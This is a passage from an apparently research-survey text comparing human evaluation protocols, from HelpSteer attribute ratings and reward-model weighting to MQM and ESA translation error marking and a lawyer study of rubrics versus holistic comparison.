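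The instructions describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", so one of the five scores is a holistic judgment. Correctness covers completeness as well as truth, which means a short answer can lose points for what it leaves out. For complexity and verbosity, a high score is neither better nor worse than a low one. Verbosity depends on the request, so two answers of the same length can get different verbosity scores.

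In the 2023 dataset, raters scored each answer separately, so the work grows in proportion to the number of answers, whereas comparing every pair takes six judgments for four answers and 45 for ten. With HelpSteer2, attribute rating became a little more like comparison. Raters scored two answers to the same prompt one after the other, because the researchers found that this made the scores better calibrated.

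### How far the raters agreed on each quality

At least three people rated each answer in HelpSteer2, and two more joined if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. The table also gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness.

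| Attribute | Agreement, first ratings | Agreement, after clearer instructions and checks | Agreement, final data | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 | | |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
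| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Raters agreed only moderately on verbosity because they had to judge whether an answer was long for its purpose, not just count its words. Raters in other studies also struggled to agree on how much an answer should include. Agreement on coherence was low because most answers scored near the top (the average was 3.64), and kappa tends to be low when nearly every item gets the same label.

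The final figures overstate how well two new raters would agree. The researchers kept the three closest ratings of each answer, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose ratings still varied widely. They discarded about half of all ratings. Some of the improvement in agreement is real because they also clarified the instructions, but the published figures do not separate the effect of clearer instructions from that of the filtering.

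The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness fell from 0.26 to 0.06 between the two datasets, and Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that length swayed the HelpSteer2 raters less. But the HelpSteer2 answers were also three times as long on average and came from several models instead of one. A correlation across thousands of different prompts can also be close to zero because useful detail raises some scores while padding lowers others. Comparing answers to the same prompt, with the content held fixed, would be a better test of length bias.

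### Giving length a negative weight

With a separate score for verbosity, the designer can decide what length is worth. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the HelpSteer2 ratings to predict all five scores, then combined them into one number:

$$\text{score} = 0.65\,H + 0.8\,C + 0.45\,K + 0.55\,X - 0.4\,V$$

*H* is helpfulness, *C* correctness, *K* coherence, *X* complexity and *V* verbosity. A larger reward model had a verbosity weight of −0.33.

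An example from the raters' instructions shows the effect. The prompt contains a paragraph about a pop song and asks, yes or no, whether the paragraph includes any religious comments. One answer is "No" and the other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph."

| | "No" | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0 | 1 |
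| Verbosity | 0 | 2 |
| Combined score without the verbosity term | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Combined score | 7.6 | 6.7 |

The verbosity term turns a near tie between the two answers into a clear lead for the short one. A longer answer can still win if it is better. Suppose a brief answer scores 3 for both helpfulness and correctness and 1 for verbosity, while a detailed one scores 4 for both and 3 for verbosity, with all other scores equal. The detailed answer gains 1.45 for its content and loses 0.8 for its length. It would stay ahead unless the verbosity penalty rose to about 0.73 per point.

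The formula also adds 0.55 for each point of complexity, which is more than it subtracts for a point of verbosity. An answer that is one point wordier and one point more expert-sounding therefore gains 0.15, even if it is no more correct or helpful. Rewarding sophisticated vocabulary in this way is close to building in a polish bias.

The researchers chose the weights that worked best on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model should give the better of two answers the higher score, and reported their results on the same test. The −0.4 weight on verbosity therefore reflects what suited this benchmark, not how much raters overvalue length. Ratings alone, like votes, cannot separate length bias from the value of extra content. A verbosity score lets the designer adjust for length but doesn't show how large the adjustment should be.

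When Wang and colleagues used the reward model to train a language model, they dropped the weights for complexity and verbosity and kept the other three. Answers averaged 1,514 characters before this training and 1,497 after. This is better than the growth in length that Singhal and others found after training on holistic rewards, and it required no length penalty. However, it is a single training run, and the model's scores on general benchmarks also changed little.

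A designer can also use the scores to request longer or shorter answers. In the 2023 work, Wang and colleagues trained a model on answers labelled with their attribute scores to teach it to match the scores a user requested. Raising the requested verbosity lengthened its answers from an average of 422 characters to 1,125. The default setting, however, was 4 for all five attributes, which produced answers averaging 1,193 characters, about twice as long as those of the same model trained without labels. With the HelpSteer2 data, the team found that requesting 2 for complexity and verbosity gave better answers than requesting 4.

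The 2023 experiments also give a reason to keep correctness as a separate score. When the researchers removed correctness from the labels, the model scored slightly lower on a test of truthfulness (0.547 compared with 0.561), while the reading level of its answers rose from 8.7 to 9.0 school grades.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

To find out whether ratings or comparisons make the better reward model, researchers need both kinds of judgment on the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides them. After scoring the two answers to a prompt on the five attributes, raters said which was better, by how much (slightly, clearly or much) and why. They could reject both answers but could not declare a tie.

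Raw agreement on the comparisons was 0.49 by the same weighted kappa, close to the 0.47 for the first helpfulness ratings. Keeping the three closest judgments and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.84, and leaving out pairs whose average preference came to zero raised it to 0.88. The 0.84 is more comparable to the 0.79 for helpfulness, so comparisons had at most a modest advantage in agreement, and the people making them had already scored both answers.

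Raters' preferences between two answers correlated at 0.90 with the difference in the answers' helpfulness scores. Comparisons also picked up some finer distinctions, since raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same language model, and tested them on RewardBench. On its hard chat questions, a reward model has to tell a very good answer from a good one.

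| Training data | Overall score | Hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five attribute scores | 92.4 | 85.5 |
| Helpfulness score only | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Written reasons for the choice | 88.1 | 82.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in it, including the strength of a preference. The results for helpfulness scores (93.0) and weighted comparisons (92.7) support this, since they differ by less than the sampling error on a test of this size, which is around half a point. Using both kinds of data gave a better score than either alone, perhaps because each contains something the other misses, though the gain of 0.7 points is also small.

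The first two rows matter most for the choice between split and overall judgments. The model trained on all five attributes did no better overall than the one trained only on helpfulness. However, the people who gave the helpfulness scores had also scored correctness, coherence and the other attributes, which may have made them think harder about the overall score. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model gains little from training on the separate scores, but not whether giving those scores helps raters judge overall quality.

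The best reward model combined both kinds of data, and training a language model with it lengthened answers from 1,729 characters to 1,843 with one training method and to 2,200 with another, a 27% increase. The model with the longest answers also did much better on a benchmark that adjusts for length, so some of the extra text was probably useful, but the judge on that benchmark was itself a language model. The earlier run with three weighted attributes did not lengthen answers, but it used a different starting model and reward model, so the difference can't be attributed to the attributes.

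A comparison can also include a rule against length. The instructions for HelpSteer2-Preference told raters to penalise unnecessary verbosity and to choose the shorter answer if two were otherwise tied. But they listed verbosity under clarity, which they ranked below formatting. In one worked example, about photosynthesis, the preferred answer is about twice as long as the other, and is preferred for its style, formatting and additional facts. Raters who follow such instructions will reward polish because they were asked to.

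### From attributes back to comparisons

For the next dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters chose between two answers and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words, without first scoring five attributes. A plausible reason for the simpler procedure is that the attributes had added little to the reward model in the 2024 results.

The researchers stress that they needed more varied and difficult material. People now use language models for long programming tasks and in many languages, which ordinary raters cannot judge well. The team therefore recruited people with science degrees, software engineering experience or fluency in one of 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions produced 40,476 comparisons. Agreement after filtering was 0.89.

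How strongly raters preferred one answer seems to depend partly on who trained them. Raters from one vendor mostly gave clear verdicts, while those from the vendor that handled the non-English material were more cautious. The researchers suggest that the vendors' training could explain this, or that the non-English prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality. The 2024 results show that the strength of a preference carries useful information, so a difference in rating habits could affect the reward model.

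The team also abandoned RewardBench because the best models scored above 95% and the benchmark contained accidental clues. In its mathematics questions, for example, the correct solutions put the final answer in a box and the incorrect ones put it after a heading, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the layout. The 2024 comparison of ratings and preferences relied entirely on RewardBench, so the near-tie it found is weaker evidence.

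Written reasons have had mixed results. They made the weakest training data in the 2024 experiment. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested their effect on human agreement by having ten people compare 100 pairs of answers for each of eight tasks. Adding written critiques raised agreement on plain text from 73.2% to 74.1%, which is within the margin of error, and on questions about images from 62.5% to 70.5%. The paper's raters also scored separate qualities, including "information richness", which requires thorough and detailed answers. Scoring a quality like this can build a preference for length into the protocol.

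### When ratings and comparisons contradict each other

Ratings and comparisons sometimes favour different answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to rate single answers from 1 to 7 for overall quality and, separately, to choose between pairs of the same answers. Across 500 human comparisons, the ratings and choices agreed only 40.6% of the time.

| Result of the two methods | Share of comparisons |
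|---|---|
| Both favoured the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One gave a tie and the other favoured an answer | 45.0% |
| They favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Most of the mismatches involve a tie. The two methods picked opposite winners for only about one in seven pairs of answers, but that is a third of the pairs for which both methods picked a winner. Ties were more common with ratings (40.8%) than with comparisons (30.9%), as expected, since two answers can share a score on a seven-point scale.

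Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the majority of three others, gave half credit if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same rule, ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). The two calculations may have combined raters differently, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that much of the apparent conflict between the methods is noise.

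Preferred and rejected answers had about the same average length in the comparisons, but the researchers limited every answer to 128 tokens, which left little room for a difference. Their examples suggest that people react differently to dense text when rating answers than when comparing them, though not always in the same direction. According to the abstract, raters scored a denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one in the comparison. In an example in the paper, people chose the dense answer in the comparison but marked it down in the ratings.

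The evaluation method also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ChatGPT's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers that a small language model wrote for each prompt. Human judges measured how often the picked answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges compared answers directly, the win rate rose from 33.9% without a reward model to 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When they rated answers one at a time, the model trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5 points and the one trained on comparisons by 4.3. A training method can therefore look better simply because the evaluation uses the same format as the training data. The same caution applies to the error-marking study by Wu, Hu and colleagues.

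### The halo effect

Helpfulness and correctness scores correlated at 0.94 in HelpSteer2. A wrong answer is seldom helpful, so the two qualities overlap. The raters could also have formed one impression of each answer and expressed it in both scores. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after he found that army officers' ratings of their men's separate qualities were suspiciously similar.

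A correlation between two scores does not show whether the qualities overlap or the rater's overall impression influenced both scores. Suppose half of the variation in each score comes from that impression, and the other half comes from things the scores do not share. The scores will correlate at 0.5 even if the qualities are unrelated. They would also correlate at 0.5 if the qualities really overlapped to that extent and the raters had no halo effect. The 2023 HelpSteer paper has the same ambiguity. It found that the other four attributes account for 73% of the variation in helpfulness. The researchers interpreted this as an explanation of what makes answers helpful, but raters may have chosen the other scores to fit their overall verdict.

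The agreement figures allow a rough check on whether raters' mistakes in one score carry over to another. If *κ* is the agreement between single raters, the reliability of an average of three ratings is approximately

$$\frac{3\kappa}{1+2\kappa}$$

For helpfulness and correctness, with *κ* at 0.79, this comes to 0.92. If a rater's errors on the two scores were independent, noise would limit the correlation between the scores to about 0.92, even if the two qualities were identical. The actual correlation is slightly higher, at 0.94, so raters probably made some of the same errors on both scores. Filtering raised *κ*, so the true limit is probably lower and the evidence for shared errors stronger.

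However, scores for separate qualities can share errors without a halo effect. A rater who overlooks a false date will reasonably score the answer too high on both correctness and helpfulness.

Researchers have better ways to detect a halo effect. They can have different people score different qualities, so that one person's impression cannot affect both scores. HelpSteer2 would allow a version of this test, because several people rated each answer. If a rater's correctness score predicts their own helpfulness score much better than it predicts another rater's, the rater's own impression connects the two. Researchers can also change only one quality of a text. If they make the wording more confident without changing the facts and the correctness score rises, raters' impression of the wording has affected their judgment of correctness.

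If HelpSteer2's ratings had a halo effect, it did not reach every score. Complexity and verbosity scores were only weakly related to helpfulness, perhaps because neither a high nor a low score on those scales is inherently better. Raters seem able to describe a text's length or vocabulary without judging its quality.

### Confident wording and reported errors

No HelpSteer attribute measures how confident a text sounds, so a designer cannot give confidence a negative weight. A separate correctness score would solve the problem only if confident wording did not affect that score. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by having language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. People then marked the errors in the answers and judged their overall quality.

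Assertiveness affected both the error labels and the overall scores. People preferred more assertive answers. The overall scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. The researchers also found preliminary evidence that training on human preferences makes a model's answers more assertive.

Suppose 100 plainly worded answers and 100 confidently worded ones each include 30 with a false statement. If raters report 24 errors in the plain answers and 15 in the confident ones, the confident answers will get higher correctness scores although they are no more accurate. Giving correctness a larger weight would then widen the gap in overall scores. Scoring correctness separately moves the bias toward confident writing into a score that looks objective, where it may be harder to notice.

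In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) wrote answers with deliberate flaws and found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. To correct this, they had the judges score accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This clearly improved language models' judgments, especially on accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments.

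Both experiments date from 2023, so the size of the effects may have changed with newer models. In a 2025 study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians scored three qualities separately, but longer answers still scored higher on correctness unless the physicians judged single sentences. Reading less text at a time may therefore limit the influence of length and style more than adding scores for the same text does.

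Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewritten pairs of answers for overall comparisons. The same pairs could also test attribute scores directly if raters scored the correctness of each version on its own. Where the exaggeration leaves the facts unchanged, any difference between the two correctness scores would measure polish bias.

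## Marking errors in translations

A reader who has only an answer to go by can easily be misled by confident wording, but a rater can check each phrase of a translation against the source. Machine translation researchers have used this advantage to compare ways of judging text on a large scale, mostly with professional translators as raters.

Much of their work concerns WMT, an annual conference that has run a competition between translation systems since 2006. Its organisers first collected separate scores for adequacy (how much of the meaning is kept) and fluency. They switched to ranking translations against each other in 2008, and in 2017 adopted Direct Assessment, in which a rater gives each translation one overall score from 0 to 100.

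### How MQM scores a sentence

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is an error-marking framework that came out of two EU research projects. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it into the version that later studies mostly follow. A rater highlights every error in a translation and gives each one a category and a severity. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale, which covers things like the format of names and addresses. A major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar, a minor error is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral one is a matter of taste. A formula then adds up the penalties for each segment, a passage of one or more sentences:

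$$\text{penalty} = 5M + m + 0.1p + 25N$$

*M* is the number of major errors, *p* the number of minor punctuation errors and *m* the number of other minor errors. *N* is 1 if the whole segment is too garbled to mark and 0 otherwise. A perfect translation scores 0, and neutral errors don't affect the score.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, print a German translation of "All collards, kale, chard is transplanted" in which the system turned collards into cabbages and chard into lard. Suppose the final full stop is missing too. A rater might mark the sentence like this:

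| Marked text | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kohlköpfe" (cabbages) | Accuracy: mistranslation | Minor | 1 |
| "Schmalz" (lard) | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| Missing full stop | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings of systems and still told them apart. Like the weights in HelpSteer2, it was chosen to suit the ranking. Kocmi and colleagues later found some independent support for it when they had raters both mark the errors in each segment and give it an overall score. The error marks matched the scores best when a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one.

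The penalty grows with the length of the text. A segment with two major errors has a penalty of 10, and Kocmi and colleagues point out that repeating the segment would raise it to 20. Freitag and colleagues limited the effect by allowing at most five marked errors per segment.

### Professional marking against crowd scores

Freitag and colleagues re-evaluated translations from the 2020 WMT competition, covering 1,418 segments from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each segment had ten translations, some by machines and some by people. Three professional translators per segment marked errors using MQM. Other professionals and, separately, crowd workers gave each translated segment an overall score from 0 to 6. WMT's original scores came from researchers and translators for the German translations and, for the English ones, from crowd workers who compared each translation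 with a reference.

The table gives the rank of each human translation among the ten versions (nine in WMT's Chinese–English ranking).

| Human translation | WMT 2020 | Crowd, overall score | Professionals, overall score | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German, A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English, A | Not scored | 2 | 1 | 1 |
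| Chinese–English, B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Professionals put every human translation above every machine translation, whether they marked errors or gave a single score. The ranking therefore changed mainly because of the raters' expertise, and much less because they marked individual errors. On the same scale, the crowd workers' average scores for the ten English–German versions spanned only 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals, so the crowd workers evidently missed many of the differences between the versions.

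Error marking appeared to make the differences between translations clearer. The paraphrased translation led the best machine translation by 20% of the range between the best and worst versions in the professionals' overall scores, and by 27% in MQM. Freitag and colleagues suggest that raters who must point to an error are less likely to penalise a translation merely for being unusual. But different professionals used the two methods, so some of the increase may be due to the raters.

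In Chinese–English, machine translations drew only about 11% more penalty for fluency than human ones but 53% more for accuracy, so a rater who went by how well the English read would have found little difference. Freitag and colleagues also blame crowd workers' preference for literal translations, which are easy to check. The paraphrase, whose writers had been told to reword an existing translation as much as possible, suffered most. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found the same preference for literal machine output among more recent crowd workers.

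In 2018, some researchers claimed that machines matched human translators on Chinese–English news. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) questioned this claim, criticizing the choice of raters and the judging of sentences without their surrounding document. The MQM results strongly supported this criticism for the systems of that time.

### Marks first, then a score

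MQM needs raters who know its categories, and Kocmi and colleagues estimate that trained experts can cost twice as much as ordinary translators or bilingual speakers. They designed Error Span Annotation (ESA) to avoid this expense. A rater marks each error as minor or major, without a category, and clicks a "missing" tag if the translation leaves something out. With the marks still visible, the rater then gives the segment an overall score from 0 to 100, which is the official result. The translation with the cabbages and the lard received a score of 17.

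ESA keeps the overall judgment but has the rater look for errors first. To test it, Kocmi and colleagues reused English–German translations by 12 systems and one person from WMT's 2023 competition. Two groups rated them with ESA, and a group with MQM experience rated them with MQM. WMT had already collected its own MQM marks and overall scores for the same segments. In the table, "not measured" means WMT's overall scores came without the necessary data.

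| | Overall score only | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment, averaged over raters | Not measured | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Agreement between groups (Pearson correlation) | Not measured | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Agreement of the same raters two months later (Pearson) | Not measured | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| The same, by Kendall's τ | Not measured | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Segment-level match with WMT's MQM scores (Kendall's τ) | 0.21 | 0.23 and 0.25 | 0.19 |
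| Errors marked per segment | None | 0.45 and 1.00 | 0.53 |

ESA took about a third less time than MQM. Kocmi and colleagues write that agreement was higher with ESA on every measure, but their figures show higher agreement for MQM on one. The comparison between groups is also biased towards ESA, because the two MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order.

The time saving depends on how thorough the raters were. WMT's MQM raters had marked 3.37 errors per segment in the same translations, more than six times as many as the MQM raters Kocmi and colleagues timed. A careful MQM rater probably takes much longer than 49 seconds, and a careful ESA rater would also need more than 34 seconds.

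ESA and the new MQM ratings each ordered 74 of the 78 system pairs (94.9%) the same way as WMT's MQM. WMT's overall scores did clearly worse and placed the human translation in the second group of systems. On single segments, however, the overall scores matched WMT's MQM about as well as the other methods did. Kocmi and colleagues say that plain scoring is much faster, but they have only anecdotal evidence, so their study doesn't establish how much time marking adds to an overall score. CH-Wang and colleagues measured the added time for open-ended answers and found only a small increase.

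A quality check showed that raters noticed errors they didn't mark. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. ESA raters marked the nonsense only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM raters, but they gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time. Their scores also matched WMT's MQM better than a formula-based penalty calculated from their marks did.

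### Two translations side by side

A rater who sees one translation at a time may mark an error in it and later miss the same error in another system's translation. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, therefore had professional translators mark errors in two translations on one screen. They compared this method with ordinary MQM and with holistic comparison, which allowed ties. The same three raters judged each translation under all three protocols. The systems in each pair were similar in quality, which makes choosing between them hard.

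| | MQM, one at a time | MQM, side by side | Holistic comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the better translation (alpha), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| The same, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Shared errors marked alike in both translations, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | None marked |
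| The same, English–German | 45% | 79% | None marked |

Marking errors one translation at a time gave no better agreement than holistic comparison. Combining the two gave the highest agreement, but only German showed much of an increase, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that the gains for expert raters were not significant.

The improvement in consistency is much larger. When two translations contained the same error, raters were far more likely to mark it in both if they saw them together. Their consistency also rose on translations that had not appeared together, from 27% to 47% for Chinese–English. Song and colleagues think comparing translations sharpened the raters' standards. Practice could also explain this rise, because the raters did the ordinary MQM in 2023 and the side-by-side work in 2024.

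Raters found more major accuracy errors in Chinese–English translations when they marked two translations side by side. Some of the increase came from errors that they had previously labelled as style or terminology, but a review of 50 segments from one system found many that they had not marked at all. This suggests that seeing a second translation can help raters notice a mistake in a translation that reads smoothly on its own.

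All three protocols ranked the systems in the same order, except for one German pair whose difference was not significant under holistic comparison. Song and colleagues estimate that holistic comparison costs about a third less than MQM, so it may be the better choice for someone who needs only a ranking. It has less power to separate systems of similar quality, since raters often call a tie. In both side-by-side protocols, agreement was highest on the shortest segments. Long segments may overload a rater who has to weigh accuracy against style across two texts.

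### What WMT used in 2025 and 2026

In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used ESA with professional raters for most language pairs and MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. The main argument for ESA is its lower cost, but the organisers could still typically afford human ratings for only 18 systems per language pair, according to the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They chose these systems partly by automatic scores, which turned out to be misleading, as one system came first in all but one of the automatic rankings but did considerably worse with human raters.

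Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs, unlike in the 2021 study. Machine translation had improved greatly in the meantime, but the change of protocol and the quality of the human translations may also have contributed to the difference.

For 2026, WMT (2026) switched to contrastive evaluation, in which raters see several translations of the same document together. It no longer uses automatic scores to exclude weak systems, and instead samples human ratings dynamically to cover nearly all entries. The human judgments are also the standard for testing automatic measures of translation quality, according to WMT's instructions for that task.

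*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the new protocol of the same name on English–Japanese translations by nine systems and one person. Raters marked errors as in ESA, then scored each translation in steps of five points, using a description of what each score range meant.

| Translations on screen | Time per segment | Gap between two raters' scores (points of 100) | Errors marked per segment |
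|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 seconds | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 seconds | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 seconds | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 seconds | 19.0 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing raters three translations per screen, which cut the time by 31% and brought raters' scores closer together. Raters read the source only once for all three. But they also marked about a fifth fewer errors, so the time per marked error fell only 13%, from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds. They may have stopped marking trivial flaws that all the translations shared, or they may have read less carefully.

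Scoring translations together could also let one translation affect another's score. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point out of 100 on average, which is small compared with most gaps between systems. Position on the screen made little difference. WMT can therefore average the scores directly, without a Bradley–Terry model to correct for which systems appeared together.

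### Why raters disagree about spans and agree about systems

Raters marking a translation can differ on whether there is an error and on where it begins and ends, as *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes. In one of Kocmi and colleagues' examples, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. The wrong verb also requires a different auxiliary elsewhere in the sentence, so one rater might mark a single span and another might mark two.

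Raters also miss errors. When the MQM raters in that study repeated their work two months later, they marked an overlapping span for only 29% of the errors, even though one shared character counted as a match. Only 12% also had the same severity and category. Their ranking of systems still matched WMT's on 94.9% of pairs of systems.

A simple model shows how raters can mark different errors and still rank two systems correctly. Suppose system A makes one error per segment on average and system B makes 1.5, and a rater notices any given error 40% of the time. A second rater will mark only 40% of the errors that the first rater marks. If errors fall at random, a rater judging a single segment will mark more errors in B's translation 34% of the time, equal numbers 46% of the time, and more errors in A's 20% of the time. Over 200 segments, the rater will mark about 80 errors for A and 120 for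 B and has less than a 1% chance of ranking the systems in the wrong order.

Differences in strictness between raters can also cancel out. Among Freitag and colleagues' Chinese–English raters, the strictest gave an average penalty of 6.27 and the most lenient 3.50, but each rater judged all ten versions of a document, so a strict rater lowered every system's score. The researchers still estimated that a reliable ranking would take about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English.

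The model assumes that raters miss the same share of errors in every system's output. If B writes more fluently and raters notice only 25% of its errors, they will mark 0.375 errors per segment for B and 0.4 for A. B will then rank above A even though it makes 50% more errors, and adding segments will make the wrong ranking more stable. High agreement on system rankings therefore does not rule out polish bias.

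WMT's 2026 data rely heavily on averaging. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked spans in the release and reports that only 19% of segment-system pairs had more than one round of marking. For the rest, nobody can check whether a second rater would have marked the same errors.

### What carries over to open-ended answers

Some of these designs should work for answers to open questions. Raters can mark errors before giving an overall score, and can see two or three answers at once while they do it. If one answer dates Amundsen's arrival at the South Pole to 1911 and another to 1912, a rater who sees both has a reason to look up the year. It also makes sense to have the same people judge every model's answer to a question. Averages can then rank models even if single marks are unreliable, but a method that trains a model on individual marks needs them to be more reliable.

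Length is harder to judge in an answer than in a translation. The source text largely determines what a translation should contain, so MQM can treat additions and omissions as errors. Freitag and colleagues' raters penalised human translators more than machines for additions, although the human translations were better overall. An answer about the South Pole has no source text to determine how much it should include, so researchers have to set a standard, as Wu and colleagues did with reference answers, or leave the judgement to raters, who often disagree about relevance.

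The translation studies offer little evidence about length bias. Kocmi and colleagues found almost no correlation between ESA scores and translation length (−0.06), but translations of the same segment seldom differ much in length, so a preference for longer text would have little effect on the scores. None of these studies measured polish bias directly.

The MQM formula would also cause problems outside translation. Like a count of false claims, it gives no credit for correct content, so a very short answer could get a perfect score of 0 if nobody marked its omissions. This problem doesn't arise among translations of the same text, because leaving half of it untranslated is a major error.

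Translations also take less time to check than open-ended answers. A professional can judge a segment in about a minute because the evidence is on the screen. A rater checking an open-ended answer may have to search for evidence on each claim, as FActScore's raters did.

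## Lawyers scoring by rubric and by comparison

A legal memo has no source text that determines what it should contain, as a translation does. Two competent lawyers advising a client on the same contract can write memos that differ in length, emphasis and conclusion. Companies that test AI systems on such work often write a rubric for each task and add up the points an answer earns. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this practice by having practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work both with rubrics and by holistic comparison. They later repeated some of the comparisons with the lengths of the answers reversed.

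### Three quality levels and two protocols

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, which Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, built from the daily work of large firms. Sixteen concern transactions, such as redrafting an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and 14 concern litigation, such as outlining a reply brief. Experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task. Most criteria add points, and some deduct points for errors.

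Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers. The prompt set one of three levels, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", and applied it to six traits at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. The model wrote 50 answers per task at each level, so two lawyers seldom saw the same answer. A legal expert checked that the levels looked realistic. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one over the intermediate one in 67 of 100.

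Of the 51 lawyers, 11 came from two large American firms and gave their time through the firms' *pro bono* programmes. Snorkel AI, a data company, recruited and paid the other 40. The median lawyer had 10 years of experience. Each worked through the tasks in random order and switched protocol after every task. In a rubric task, the lawyer scored one answer from each level. In a comparison task, the lawyer saw the three possible pairs of such answers and had to pick a winner from each. No lawyer used both protocols on the same task, so a rubric score could not influence a later choice. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

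### Recovering the intended order

Yang and colleagues measured how well each protocol put the answers in the order that the prompts were designed to produce. The win rate is based on single judgments and is the share of pairs in which a lawyer chose the answer from the higher level or gave it a higher score. Equal rubric scores count as half a win, and guessing gives 50%.

The other measure pools the lawyers before it looks at the order. For each task, the researchers averaged the rubric scores at each level, or fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the choices. Either method ranks the three levels. Spearman's rank correlation then compares this ranking with the intended one. With three levels and no ties, it is

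$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d_I^2 + d_G^2 + d_E^2}{4}$$

where each *d* is the number of places by which a level (intermediate, good or excellent) is out of position. The intended order gives 1, swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5, and reversing the whole order gives −1. Random orders average 0.

| | Holistic comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate for single judgments | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
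| Tasks with good above intermediate, after pooling | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks with excellent above good, after pooling | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks with excellent above intermediate, after pooling | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

Comparison did better than rubric scoring on both win rate (95% interval for the gap, 6.7 to 18.6 points) and rank correlation (95% interval for the gap, 0.494 to 1.021). A comparison also took about 40% as long as a rubric score. Even for the widest difference in quality, excellent against intermediate, the pooled rubric scores gave the right order in only 17 of 30 tasks, about what would be expected by chance.

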